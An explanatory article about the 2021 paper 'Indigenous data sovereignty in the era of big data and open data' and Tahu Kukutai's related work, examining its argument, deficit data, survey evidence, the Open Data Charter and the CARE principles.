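# "Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Era of Big Data and Open Data" (2021) and Tahu Kukutai's related work

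## The article, its authors and its argument

*Indigenous data sovereignty in the era of big data and open data* (2021) is a fourteen-page article about who should control information on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, the Indigenous peoples of Australia. Its authors are Maggie Walter, Raymond Lovett, Bobby Maher, Bhiamie Williamson, Jacob Prehn, Gawaian Bodkin-Andrews and Vanessa Lee. The *Australian Journal of Social Issues*, a peer-reviewed journal, published it online on 28 October 2020 and in print in June 2021. Walter and her co-authors argue that Indigenous people will be overexposed to new uses of government data and are unlikely to get an equal share of the benefits. To remedy this, they propose that Indigenous people govern the data about themselves.

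Tahu Kukutai, a Māori demographer in New Zealand, did not write the article, but it is easy to confuse with two works she helped produce. One is the Routledge book *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Policy* (2021), which she edited with Walter, Stephanie Russo Carroll and Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear. The other is *Indigenous data sovereignty*, a 2019 chapter in the handbook *The State of Open Data*, which she wrote with Rainie (the same person as Russo Carroll), Walter and other colleagues. Kukutai also wrote a 2019 chapter on good data practices with Lovett and Lee, so she has worked with people who wrote the article and shares much of their thinking.

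### Two networks

All seven authors belong to Maiam nayri Wingara, a collective of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander academics that began in 2017. Its name comes from three languages, Mer, Palawa Kani and D'harawal, and Lovett, Prehn and colleagues translate it roughly as welcoming good knowledge or thinking in *Knowledge and power* (2020). Walter describes two of the group's early decisions in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2026), a magazine piece on the movement from the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia. The group refused government funding so that it could criticise freely, and it set out to "write the canon" by publishing so thoroughly that anyone searching for the subject would find Indigenous scholars first. The article fits that plan. Because all seven advocate the position they defend, there is good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though not to dismiss them.

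Kukutai's network is Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori counterpart. According to its *Our Data, Our Sovereignty, Our Future*, the idea for the network came from a July 2015 workshop that the Australian academy hosted. The network formed that October and approved its charter in April 2016. Kukutai was a founding member and sat on the working group. Te Mana Raraunga's *The People Involved* now lists her among the former members who advise it.

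### What the terms mean

*Indigenous data* means information or knowledge, in any format, about Indigenous people, their lands, resources or cultures. Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2018) gives examples such as land titles and water records, health and school records, oral literature and ancestral knowledge. Four of the article's authors wrote it as a briefing paper for a 2018 summit in Canberra.

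*Indigenous data sovereignty* is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern how Indigenous data are collected, owned and used. *Indigenous data governance* is the decision-making arrangements through which they exercise that right. The briefing paper does not count advisory panels, consultations, workshops or written submissions as governance, because people can take part in all of them without gaining any say in the outcome.

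Maiam nayri Wingara's website defines Indigenous data sovereignty as "The right of Indigenous Peoples to exercise ownership over Indigenous Data", and the Academy reproduces this definition with a notice that nobody may change it, even in paraphrase. Yet in the article, Walter and colleagues describe a right "to govern the collection, ownership, and application of data". A health department that shared every decision about a hospital dataset but kept legal title to it would largely meet the article's definition but not the website's. Lovett and colleagues complain that the Australian state has responded to the movement by calling its definitions "emergent", which they regard as a myth. They have a fair case on the core idea, since every version puts Indigenous peoples in charge of decisions, but the state has a point about ownership because the definitions differ there.

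*Big data* are very large, often linked datasets that people analyse by computer, frequently for purposes other than the original one. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga*, a guide from New Zealand's national academy, adds the usual markers of volume, speed and variety. *Open data* are data that anyone may freely use, reuse and redistribute. Walter and colleagues treat the two together because demand for big data creates pressure to open public records, but a dataset can be one without the other. New Zealand's Integrated Data Infrastructure, which links de-identified records on health, education, tax and income for research, is big data but not open data. Linkage and publication raise different problems for communities, and the same rule may not solve both.

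### The argument, step by step

The article makes a conceptual argument. Its abstract describes no new survey, experiment or dataset, and its conclusion depends on linked claims of quite different kinds.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Data are a cultural and economic asset | Definition, partly a value judgement | For the economic half, evidence of who earns or saves money from a dataset |
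| Indigenous peoples have a right to govern data about them | Value judgement | No measurement; the case rests on law and political principle |
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are overrepresented in data on disadvantage | Empirical claim | Their share of prison, welfare or child-protection records against their share of the population |
| They will be overrepresented where agencies apply new data technologies | Forecast | Whom a tool selects in use, against whom staff selected before |
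| They have little say over how agencies use the data | Empirical claim | A list of who can approve or refuse collection, linkage and release |
| Open data discussions ignore Indigenous data | Empirical claim | A reading of open data policies and publications |
| They will not share equally in the benefits | Forecast | Services, income and usable local data for each group, before and after release |
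| Indigenous data governance can reduce the risks and bring collective benefits | Forecast | Outcomes for similar datasets with and without it |

These steps contain two separate arguments. The first is that if Indigenous peoples have a right to govern their data, they have it even where agencies would have used the data well. The second argument is based on likely harm. On its own, it justifies whatever protection works best, which might be Indigenous governance or an ordinary privacy law. A reader who doubts the right therefore needs much better evidence for the last row of the table than a reader who accepts it.

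The right rests on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2007. Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (2018), the statement from the Canberra summit, cites thirteen of the Declaration's 46 articles. Rainie and colleagues explain how the Declaration applies to data. Articles 3, 5 and 23 give Indigenous peoples self-determination, including control over their economic, social and cultural development. Planning that development requires data, so self-determination does too. Article 18 adds a right to take part, through their own procedures, in decisions that affect their rights.

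This reasoning strongly supports a right of access and gives decent support to a share in decisions. Its support for ownership is weaker, because a nation can plan its health services with good hospital statistics that somebody else owns. The Declaration is also non-binding, as Walter and Carroll acknowledge in the opening chapter of the Routledge book. They report that eighteen leaders of the movement, from seven countries, met in Oñati in the Basque Country in 2019, judged the Declaration "necessary but insufficient", and called for Indigenous-designed laws as well. Australia has declared its support for the Declaration, but that does not by itself give anyone a data right they can enforce in court.

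The safest empirical claim is that Indigenous people are overrepresented in data on disadvantage. Walter and Carroll report that Indigenous people make up at least a quarter of Australia's prisoners but less than four percent of its population. They do not dispute such numbers, but they object to what governments choose to count, which Walter calls "5D data" (difference, disparity, disadvantage, dysfunction and deprivation), and to the story officials build on it.

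The forecast is plausible because an agency that ranks people by risk will draw on the records it already has, which contain the most information about poor and heavily policed people. Walter and Carroll point out that removing ethnicity from a model does not solve this, since many other variables correlate with ethnicity. But overrepresentation among the people a tool selects is not in itself harmful. A tool that found families with unclaimed benefits would also select many Indigenous families, and few would object. The forecast becomes a warning only if agencies mainly use such tools to watch and penalise people, or if they misread the records.

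The claim that Indigenous people have little say is about the power to decide. Lovett and colleagues write that Indigenous experts have worked on every part of government data systems, mostly as advisers. They also name two Indigenous-led studies, the Yawuru Wellbeing Survey and Mayi Kuwayu, a national study of culture and wellbeing that Lovett directs. One result of the lack of decision-making power is that standard collections do not record which First Nation or language group a person belongs to, so a nation cannot find out from official statistics how many members it has or where they live.

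Walter and Carroll discuss at length why governments keep collecting data in this way. The book's fifteen chapters range from Pueblo communities in New Mexico to the Sámi in Sweden and victims of conflict in Colombia. The opening chapter offers a general theory, drawing on James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a 1998 study of how large social schemes go wrong. Scott argued that disaster requires four conditions: a state that reduces a complex society to categories it can record, great confidence in technical progress, the power to coerce, and a population too weak to resist. Walter and Carroll find all four in Indigenous policy in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and they see official enthusiasm for big data and open data as a present-day example of that confidence in technical progress.

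Walter and Carroll's main evidence is that an 1858 inquiry into destitute Aboriginal people and a 2016 Productivity Commission report describe much the same deprivation. The comparison is damning, but it does not show that the data helped to cause the failure. Dispossession and poverty could account for both the bad outcomes and the bleak statistics, in which case better data would describe the problem more fairly without doing much to fix it. They answer that statistics shape which solutions officials consider at all. When governments saw low school attendance as a matter of family choices, they sent attendance officers, although reports had also pointed to poor teaching and missing services.

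Walter and colleagues overstate one step of their argument when they write that debates and publications on open data show an "absence of any consideration of Indigenous data issues". Taken literally, this is false, because Walter had co-written a 2019 chapter on these issues with Rainie and Kukutai for a handbook on open data. In that chapter, Rainie and colleagues make the more defensible claim that open data policy had developed with "minimal Indigenous engagement", and that the drafters of the Open Data Charter, an international statement of principles, had probably not involved Indigenous peoples. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, because people who had no part in writing a rule have reason to doubt that it suits them.

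The evidence on unequal benefits is mixed. The 2018 briefing paper lists "restricted" among the faults of existing Indigenous data (the R in Walter's acronym BADDR) and criticizes statistical agencies for withholding data that communities need. Open data would remove that barrier, which is why Lovett and colleagues saw an opportunity in the Australian government's 2020 bill to widen access to federal data. But communities may not be able to use the data they are given. Rainie and colleagues cite Mexico, which has a well-established open data platform, but where only 15 percent of Indigenous people report access to a computer and 10 percent to the internet. These figures may not apply to Australia, and they show unequal access to technology rather than unequal benefits from open data. Still, they make it hard to assume that free access benefits everyone equally.

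### What the authors want done

The same seven people wrote *Knowledge and power*, a short commentary in *Australian Aboriginal Studies*, in the year the article went online. There they turn the general remedy into proposals for Australia:

- **Indigenous standards for existing data systems.** These would work rather like privacy standards. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people would write them, assess agencies against them and accredit those that comply.
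- **Governance of priority datasets.** Someone would systematically identify the government-held datasets that matter most to Indigenous communities, and those datasets would then come under Indigenous decision-making processes.
- **A separate Indigenous data infrastructure, with its own authority.** It would bring existing data back into Indigenous hands, create new data items, and collect and analyse data for Indigenous purposes. It would also train people to do the work.

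The proposals would require governments to give up very different amounts of power. An agency could adopt the standards and keep control of everything it holds, whereas the separate authority would take over functions that governments now perform. In the Routledge book, Kukutai and Donna Cormack argue that the settler state cannot fully accommodate Indigenous data sovereignty because it regards itself as the only source of sovereignty. They support Indigenous governance of government data as a limited version, but fear that officials will adopt voluntary principles and stop there. By that reasoning, the standards are the proposal most likely to succeed, but also the easiest to reduce to a formality unless agencies that fail accreditation face consequences.

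Lovett and colleagues do not say who would sit on the authority, who would pay for it, or how it would settle a dispute between two nations over one dataset. These are serious gaps, given how strongly the authors object to treating Indigenous Australians as a single population.

They do report an objection they say they often meet, that Indigenous people are asking for a special privilege no other group in Australia has. They reply that the Declaration creates no additional rights and only explains how human rights apply to peoples whose rights states have often violated. They add that people who raise the objection assume existing institutions are neutral, when governments designed them to exclude Indigenous people. They say they want the same right settler society already has to create knowledge about itself and plan with it.

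The strength of this objection depends on whether Indigenous peoples are compared with other groups of citizens or with governments. The proposals do look unusual for a group of citizens, since a migrant community or a country town does not normally accredit government datasets. They look ordinary for a government, because every government collects data on its own population and decides who may see it. Rainie and colleagues explicitly compare Indigenous peoples with governments when they call them "political entities" and more than stakeholders. If a reader accepts that description, the objection is much weaker. A reader who rejects it could still support better access and more Indigenous data analysts, but would have no reason to support an Indigenous data authority.

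## What statistical studies show about aggregation and deficit narratives

The article's claim that Indigenous people are overrepresented in data on disadvantage echoes Walter's earlier critique of "5D data", which is data on difference, disparity, disadvantage, dysfunction and deprivation. Examples include rates of arrest, illness, unemployment and school absence. She wrote about 5D data in a chapter of Kukutai and Taylor's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda* (2016), an early book on the subject. She argues that because governments collect little other data on Indigenous people, these figures become most of what other Australians know about them.

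Her later acronym, BADDR, also covers how agencies produce and share data. The 2018 briefing paper pairs each of the five faults with a kind of data that Indigenous people need instead:

| Fault | Complaint | Data need |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming | Agencies keep comparing Indigenous people with a non-Indigenous norm and rate them as the problem | "Lifeworld" data on peoples, cultures, communities, resilience, goals and successes |
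| Aggregate | National and state totals imply that all Indigenous people share one culture and geography | Disaggregated data that communities can use to plan services |
| Decontextualised | The figures describe individuals and families apart from their social and cultural setting | Contextualised data on the wider conditions in which disadvantage occurs |
| Deficit | Government priorities decide the topics | Data on Indigenous priorities, beyond problems |
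| Restricted | Official agencies lock the data away | Data that Indigenous people can get at and that suit their purposes |

*Lifeworld* is Walter's word for everyday life as Indigenous people experience it, both within their own cultures and under a state that colonised them.

In the *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Masterclass* workbook (2024), Maher and Walter use "reductive" rather than "restricted" for the R in the list. By "reductive" they mean data in which being Indigenous is a yes-or-no variable. "Restricted" was the only one of the original five faults that open data could fix directly.

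The briefing paper's "paradox" is that Indigenous people have both too much data and too little. Governments hold a huge number of records about their problems, but a community that wants to plan a program often finds nothing it can use, and more records of the same kind would not help much. In *The voice of Indigenous data* (2018), an essay in Griffith Review, Walter describes a 2017 symposium where speakers from Bourke, Broome, Wadeye and other communities all complained that they lacked data to plan and evaluate their projects. Many had resorted to collecting their own.

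Walter extends this point to data linkage, arguing that joining health, school, welfare and justice records gives "a bigger ball of data" from which only deficit-framed explanations can emerge. That goes too far. If someone linked hearing tests to attendance records and found that children with untreated ear disease missed more school, both files would be 5D data, but the result would point to a failure of health care rather than of parents. Linkage cannot, however, supply a variable that nobody collected, such as how teachers treat the children.

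### What averages hide and what it costs to split them

The complaint about aggregate data is the easiest to check because it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a government counts 1,000 Indigenous people in a region, with 900 in a city where 10% are unemployed and 100 in a remote town where 60% are. That makes 90 unemployed people in the city and 60 in the town, so the combined rate is 15%, which describes neither place. An official working from the combined rate would think the city somewhat worse off than it is and miss the crisis in the town, which has 10% of the people but 40% of the unemployed.

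In the introduction to *Indigenous Children Growing Up Strong* (2017), Walter, Karen Martin and Bodkin-Andrews report that 25% of Indigenous families lived in overcrowded housing, but the rate was 58% for households in very remote areas and 13% in major cities. A housing program designed around the national figure would suit few places.

Walter (2022), in *Exploring and Researching the Indigenous Life Course*, asks what the variable "Indigenous" represents when it combines the Yolngu of remote Arnhem Land with the Wurundjeri of Melbourne. But her paper also shows why the category is worth keeping. In the 2021 census, the median age of the Indigenous population was between 23 and 26 in every state, compared with 38 for the non-Indigenous population. A national figure for age loses little because the states are so similar. Whether to split the data depends on how much the groups differ on the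 measure being studied, and an analyst can learn that only by splitting the data and comparing them.

Splitting the data can also mislead, because estimates from small samples are less reliable. If a survey interviews one person in ten in the invented region, it reaches 90 people in the city but only ten in the town. The town's true unemployment rate is 60%, but about nine times in ten the survey's estimate will fall somewhere between 40% and 80%. Chance differences in who answers could therefore make the rate appear to halve in a year when nothing changed.

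Australia's main household survey, the Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia study, has this problem at national scale. It began with 259 Indigenous respondents, which Walter considers too few to analyse meaningfully. There are more than 250 First Nations, so an even spread would give about one respondent for each.

A full count removes the sampling problem but puts people's privacy at risk. If a table for the town breaks unemployment down by age and sex, it may show a single unemployed woman over 60, and her neighbours will know who she is. Larger cells can also reveal personal information. If all six young men in the table are unemployed, anyone who knows a young man in the town learns that he is unemployed. Agencies respond by merging small groups or limiting access, which brings back the aggregate and restricted data that Walter objects to. Her demands for finer data and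 for easier access therefore conflict. Community control might help, since a community could hold detailed records without publishing them. But it could also make privacy worse for some people, because their relatives and neighbours would be in charge of the records.

Neither approach helps with people who are missing from the data. Six of the article's authors returned to this subject in *Indigenous Peoples and the Australian census* (2021), written with Lee-Ah Mat (named Vanessa Lee in the article) and Roxanne Jones. They report the Australian Bureau of Statistics' estimate that the 2016 census missed 17.5% of Indigenous people. The Bureau checks the count by visiting about 50,000 households afterwards. The paper attributes much of the undercount to distrust and to a belief that the census does little for Indigenous communities.

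They also cite Julie Andrews, who interviewed twenty Indigenous people in Melbourne. One told her that families in public housing may report four residents when eight live there, because they fear eviction. Twenty interviews cannot show how common this is, but if it is common, official overcrowding rates are too low, and analysts cannot correct them by breaking the data down further. People may answer more honestly when they trust whoever holds their answers, which is a practical reason for Indigenous control that does not depend on accepting a right to it.

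### The children's study

The Longitudinal Study of Indigenous Children, also called Footprints in Time, provides the best test of whether missing context matters. In 2008, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research officers interviewed the main carers of 1,677 children at 11 sites. Of these children, 968 were babies and toddlers and 709 were aged between three and a half and five. The interviewers have kept going back to the families. The Department of Social Services funds and manages the study, and a steering committee guides it. Walter has served on the committee since it began in 2003 or 2004, and calls the study unique in Australia because the committee is mostly Indigenous.

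Walter says in the Academy's 2026 magazine piece that poverty, family structure and similar factors explained only 5% of the variation in wellbeing scores between children. When she and her colleagues added questions about safety, bullying and the school environment, the figure rose above 50%. Walter concludes that the answers officials do not want "are always about institutions, not Indigenous people."

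Relying on these numbers would be unwise. The magazine does not name the analysis, the measure of wellbeing or the statistical model, and the percentages do not obviously match anything in the 2017 book, whose regressions predict other outcomes, such as parents' confidence in their parenting, school results and whether a child likes the teacher. The choice of measure matters a great deal. *What promotes social and emotional wellbeing in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children?* (2018), an article from the Australian Institute of Family Studies, warns that mainstream mental health tools do not adequately capture the wellbeing of Indigenous families.

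Even if the numbers are right, they do not show that poverty is unimportant. If most families in a sample are poor, differences in income cannot explain much of the variation among their children, but poverty may still explain much of the gap between those children and better-off children elsewhere. The results also depend on how poverty is measured. *The impact of racial discrimination on the health of Australian Indigenous children*, which uses the same study, compared family income and financial strain as measures and chose financial strain, partly because the results for income were generally close to zero. An analyst who used income alone might conclude that poverty hardly matters.

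The jump to 50% could also be partly an artefact. The Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which Lovett used to measure resilience in the 2017 book, includes an item on whether other children pick on or bully the child. If Walter's team used that questionnaire as their outcome, bullying would be part of both the predictor and the outcome. The reported rate of bullying also depends on who answers. According to *Bullied Because of Their Teeth*, an analysis of 766 children in the study, 44% of the children reported that they had experienced bullying, but only 33.6% of parents reported it.

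Other analyses support the weaker claim that schools matter. In a fact sheet on the study, Dinku, Howard-Wagner and colleagues link bullying and racism at school to lower odds of positive social and emotional wellbeing. They also link financial stress to lower odds, so economic hardship remains relevant. The Department of Social Services' *Helping Spirits Stay Strong* summarises research on 14 waves of interviews, which found that young people who felt safe and supported at school were about half as likely to report self-harm, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts. This resembles Walter's figure only by coincidence, because a 50% lower likelihood compares two groups of young people and could occur even if feeling safe explained only a small part of the variation between individuals.

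None of this proves that unsafe schools cause the distress, since an unhappy child may attract bullies or see the same school as more hostile. Repeated interviews help show which came first. *Effects of racism on the socio-emotional wellbeing of Aboriginal Australian children* (Macedo, Smithers and colleagues, 2019) used the study to examine wellbeing one to two years after children were exposed to racism. This is a better design than asking about racism and wellbeing at the same time, but a third factor, such as a troubled neighbourhood, could still affect both.

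The sample also limits what researchers can infer about Indigenous children in general. *Protective Factors against Self-Harm and Suicidality among Australian Indigenous Adolescents* explains that the study's designers chose the 11 communities deliberately instead of sampling at random. Families have also left the study, and Dinku and colleagues' sample shrank from 1,671 to 1,205 over the period they examined. The data are therefore much better for studying associations between factors than for estimating how many Indigenous children have a given problem.

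The study shows that asking different questions produces a different picture. More than two thirds of parents rated being Indigenous as most important or very important to who they are. Lovett found that around three quarters of the children had normal levels of resilience, wherever they lived, and that children who took part in cultural events tended to be more resilient. The study also recorded hardship that an ordinary disadvantage survey might miss. Families reported going to a funeral more often than any other life event, and parents often mentioned that their child had two pairs of shoes, one for school and one for funerals.

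Walter credits Mayi Kuwayu, Lovett's Indigenous-led national study, with showing a link between racism and poor health and wellbeing. Its researchers have also addressed the worry about mainstream tools by testing a culturally modified version of the Kessler scale, a standard questionnaire on psychological distress. Indigenous leadership changes which correlations researchers can look for, though those correlations still don't establish cause. Showing that it also improves the answers would require running similar surveys with and without Indigenous leadership and comparing who takes part and what they disclose.

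Walter has worked on a smaller survey of this kind with a Larrakia organisation in Darwin. According to *Fundamental Principles for Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Bruns, 2024), a report of a talk by Walter, respondents described race relations as bad and getting worse, and their personal circumstances made little difference to how white people treated them. Walter infers that nothing Indigenous people could do would change that treatment. The result counts against the idea that racism falls mainly on poorer people, but a weak correlation in one city is not enough to support such a broad conclusion.

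### News coverage and public attitudes

The evidence so far concerns what the data leave out, but the deficit argument also depends on the data affecting how people think. In the handbook chapter *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Implications for Data Journalism*, Kukutai and Walter argue that 5D data shape how non-Indigenous people understand Indigenous peoples, largely through the news. They urge data journalists to consult Indigenous data experts and to examine how governments produce and use the figures.

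Kukutai and Walter rely mainly on a 2014 report by Melissa Stoneham on a study of Aboriginal health coverage in four prominent Australian online and print sources. About three quarters of the articles were negative, on topics such as alcohol, child abuse, violence and suicide, while 15% were positive and 11% were neutral. They give the ratio as seven negative articles to every positive one, but the percentages work out to about five to one.

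Five to one is still a heavy imbalance, but its meaning is less clear because health news is often about illness and danger, whoever the patients are. To show that journalists treat Aboriginal health differently, the researchers would also need to count stories about other people's health, which is the sort of comparison Walter distrusts. An article's topic is also a poor guide to whom it blames. An article on suicide might fault the family or a government that closed the local clinic, and it would count as negative either way.

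An experiment could show what readers believe after reading an article, which a content analysis cannot. Researchers would randomly assign non-Indigenous Australians to read one of three texts: a bare statistic, such as an imprisonment rate; the same statistic with an account of its causes; or, as a control, something unrelated. They would then ask all three groups whom they blamed and which policies they supported. Because the assignment would be random, the researchers could attribute any large difference in the answers to the text.

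The result is hard to predict. A bare disparity might confirm a stereotype for one reader and make another angry at the government, and the average could hide both reactions. Even a clear result would not show how long the effect lasts or what years of repeated coverage do. Still, the experiment would test the weakest step in Kukutai and Walter's argument. Their chapter shows that negative coverage is common and gives a plausible account of its effects, but it has no experiment of this kind to connect the two.

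### Whether comparison is the problem

Critics of the deficit argument can reply that comparisons are needed to show injustice. The Indigenous share of Australia's prisoners is alarming only because it is so much larger than the Indigenous share of the population. A government that stopped publishing such comparisons would be harder to hold to account.

Indigenous advocates themselves use comparisons for this purpose. Walter, Martin and Bodkin-Andrews justify the children's study partly by reporting that Indigenous children are nearly three times as likely as non-Indigenous children to die between the ages of one and four. In the foreword to Mission Australia's *National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Youth Report* (2020), Tom Calma, an Aboriginal elder and human rights advocate, says that Indigenous young people's results give clues about what support they need, both alone and when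 compared with non-Indigenous young people's results.

Walter argues that agencies make too many comparisons and don't explain them enough. In her Griffith Review essay, she asks what use there is in recording a child's school attendance without also recording the school's resources and how well its teachers relate to Aboriginal families. The attendance figure is accurate, but on its own it leaves the child and parents as the only visible explanation for absences. On this view, officials could keep making comparisons, but they should add the missing context and let Indigenous people help decide what to measure.

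The part about context is well supported. *Social and emotional developmental vulnerability at age five in Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal children in New South Wales* compared 7,384 Aboriginal children with 95,104 others in their first year of school. The study measured the gap and examined how much of it socioeconomic disadvantage and circumstances around birth could explain. It also reported that 84% of the Aboriginal children scored above the threshold for vulnerability on social competence. A study like this can expose an inequality without presenting a whole population as failing. However, it cannot identify causes missing from the linked records, and it still uses non-Indigenous children as the benchmark.

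*Indigenous rights-based approaches to decolonising research methodologies in settler colonial contexts* describes a method that avoids that benchmark. The method, from a collaboration between the researchers Anderson and Forbes, matches peers within a cohort instead of measuring Indigenous achievement against non-Indigenous results. This suits a school that wants to know what helps its Indigenous students do well, and communities need such comparisons to choose programs. But if every student in the cohort attends an underfunded school, the comparison will not reveal the underfunding, so communities also need comparisons with non-Indigenous results to argue for funding.

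The evidence for control is weaker. Walter reports asking the Bureau of Statistics in 2004 and 2015 how many Indigenous staff worked in its Indigenous statistics area, and both times the answer was none. This helps explain why the official questions neglected what Indigenous people wanted to know, though it does not prove that different staff would have asked better ones. The children's study is more persuasive because it has a mostly Indigenous steering committee and did ask about culture, racism and schools. But a government department owns and runs it. Its record supports giving Indigenous people real influence over what a survey asks, but it does not show that they need a separate data authority to get that influence.

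## What policies and cases show about open data and automated decisions

The abstract's claims about open data are brief, but Rainie and colleagues make a similar case at length in their 2019 chapter, which examines the Open Data Charter. Governments, campaigners and experts developed the Charter in 2015. It sets out six principles for publishing government data, and governments adopt it voluntarily. Rainie and colleagues object to three of the principles.

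### Objections to the Charter

Under "open by default", a government publishes its data unless it can justify withholding them. Rainie and colleagues mainly object that this bypasses Indigenous peoples' right to decide which of their data to share. They also doubt the common claim that open debate will correct bad interpretations, because it assumes that everyone can get a hearing. For example, a remote community without a statistician is unlikely to rebut a national newspaper's story before it causes harm.

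The rule allows exceptions. Governments that adopt the Open Data Charter's *ODC Principles* accept that there are legitimate reasons to withhold some data, and they agree to observe domestic laws and international standards on matters such as privacy. A sympathetic government could count the UN Declaration among those standards and let a First Nation refuse publication. But the Charter does not require this, so the First Nation would depend on the goodwill of officials.

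The principle on governance and citizen engagement assumes that people who can see government data will hold officials to account and help improve services. Rainie and colleagues worry about people reading the figures without knowing the history behind them. For example, chronic disease might be more common among Indigenous people in cities than among those on remote traditional lands. A government could use this to justify cutting health funding for the remote communities, when the difference may exist because sick people had to leave them to get treatment.

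The error can be large. In a hypothetical example, a city and a remote area each have 1,000 Indigenous residents, of whom 200 are chronically ill. The remote area has no specialist clinic, so 100 of its patients move to the city. The disease rate is then 11% in the remote area (100 of 900 people) and 27% in the city (300 of 1,100), although both began at 20%. If remote services were worse and more patients left, the remote area would look even healthier.

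This example supports involving Indigenous people in the analysis more than it supports withholding the data. An official with private access to the same table could make the same mistake, and a remote health service is more likely to catch it if the table is public. Publishing where patients lived before they moved would also help.

The Charter's principle on development and innovation presents open data as a way to fight poverty and inequality. Rainie and colleagues welcome the aim, but point out that governments have targeted Indigenous peoples with development policy for decades and rarely asked for their solutions. Governments and Indigenous peoples may also disagree about what development is, especially where it affects the environment. A mining company and a First Nation could both use open geological data, but the company would probably benefit more. The Charter's drafters acknowledged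 that poorer people are less able to use open data, which is hard to reconcile with their description of it as "by its nature, an equitable resource".

### Collective privacy

Most privacy law protects identifiable individuals. Governments that follow the Charter therefore remove personal details before they publish data, which is usually enough to satisfy the law. Collective privacy is a group's interest in controlling information about itself, even when no individual can be identified. If a health department published the rate of sexually transmitted infections in a named community of 800 people, it might expose everyone who lives there to gossip and stigma without identifying any patient.

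Individual consent does not solve this problem either. Kukutai and Walter point out that one person's genetic data also contain information about relatives who never agreed to share it. In *Indigenous Peoples, Data, and the Coloniality of Surveillance* (2022), Cormack and Kukutai add the example of groups that analysts create, such as the children of imprisoned parents. An agency can make decisions about the members of such a group even though nobody joins it or speaks for it.

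The Charter asks governments to release data free of charge, under an unrestrictive licence and without making users register. A community would then permanently lose control of its data, because it would have no way to know who had copied the data or to attach conditions to later uses. Cormack and Kukutai found few working examples of group privacy protection. The exception they give is Canada, where some First Nations have passed their own privacy laws based on OCAP, a set of First Nations principles on the ownership, control, access and possession of data.

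### The CARE principles

The international movement responded with the CARE principles, which researchers began drafting at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018 and released in 2019. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020), which Lovett co-wrote, explains the principles and gives early examples of their use. The right-hand column below applies each principle to an imaginary hospital dataset.

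| Principle | What it requires | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples can use the data and gain from them | A community health service gets local admission rates it can plan with |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples set the rules, including for data that others hold | An Indigenous body approves or refuses requests from researchers |
| Responsibility | Data users build respectful relationships and invest in community skills | The hospital trains local analysts |
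| Ethics | Indigenous peoples assess harms, benefits and future uses | The Indigenous body reviews a proposal to reuse old records in a prediction tool |

CARE complements the FAIR principles of 2016, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with other data) and reusable. CARE goes beyond these properties of the data to consider the people affected and the purpose of the work. FAIR data need not be open, since "accessible" can mean accessible to people with permission. A dataset could therefore satisfy both sets of principles if outsiders could find its description in a catalogue but had to ask an Indigenous body for the contents. The two conflict when that body refuses a reuse that researchers consider valuable, and CARE's principle of authority to control means very little unless the refusal stands.

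Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan (2026) show in *Open data meets data justice* why it matters who sets the rules. When India built the Narmada dam, it tied compensation for displaced people to land ownership records. This excluded many families who had no title deeds, even though their communities recognised their claims. Publishing the records more widely or in a better format would not have helped these families, because the state did not count claims without deeds.

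CARE also has a gap, because a principle cannot determine who exercises the authority. CODATA (2025), an international body for research data, published an account of a conference session on data about Taiwan's Indigenous peoples. The writer asked a presenter whether the knowledge belonged to his institute, the Taiwanese government or the peoples themselves, and got no clear answer. The question is easiest to answer where a nation has a working government. Rainie and colleagues describe the Ktunaxa Nation in Canada, which plans to agree with the federal and provincial governments on terms for opening its data. The question is much harder to answer for a national dataset that covers hundreds of nations, or for people in cities who have lost contact with their nations.

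Disagreement within a group is harder still. Under the Māori data sovereignty principles, collective rights prevail over individual ones in some contexts. That makes sense if one member wants to publish a family's genetic data, but it would be troubling if leaders used the principle to stop a member from publishing evidence of the leaders' misconduct. An Indigenous data authority would need to have an appeals process and publish its reasons for refusals, as a government department does.

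### Whether open data advocates listened

The 2019 chapter gives further evidence against Walter and colleagues' claim that open data discussions ignored Indigenous issues. In 2016 Indigenous researchers held an International Indigenous Open Data Summit alongside the open data conference in Madrid, with more than 25 participants from countries including Australia, New Zealand and Taiwan. Canada's open government plan for 2018–20 included Indigenous engagement. The chapter reports that Māori and Australian advocates spoke at a 2018 UN consultation on big data and open data in Sydney. Carroll and colleagues add that after CARE was released, a working group of the Charter organisation discussed it.

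The discussions seem to have changed little since then. Rainie and colleagues asked the Charter's custodians to recognise Indigenous data sovereignty in the next revision. Open data advocates had argued fiercely about "open by default" during a 2018 review, but the Charter's website still carries the six principles of 2015, which do not mention Indigenous peoples. The organisation has moved further in its broader statement of aims, *Who We Are*. There it wants data open by default "unless it would demonstrably infringe human rights", and it refers to the rights of communities as well as people. That gives Indigenous peoples a better argument, although they would still have to demonstrate the harm.

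Canada has been slow to follow engagement with action. It promised to work with Indigenous governments and organisations on a framework for identifying non-sensitive data that officials should share with them. In December 2025, the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2025) listed that work as not started, with a deadline of March 2027.

### The danger of closed data

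Restricting data also carries a serious risk, because it can help governments hide their failures. Santoro and colleagues describe the early days of the second Trump administration, when US agencies reportedly altered or removed public datasets, especially on health and the environment, and researchers rushed to save copies. A government that wanted to hide bad figures on Indigenous deaths in custody could claim to be respecting Indigenous data sovereignty.

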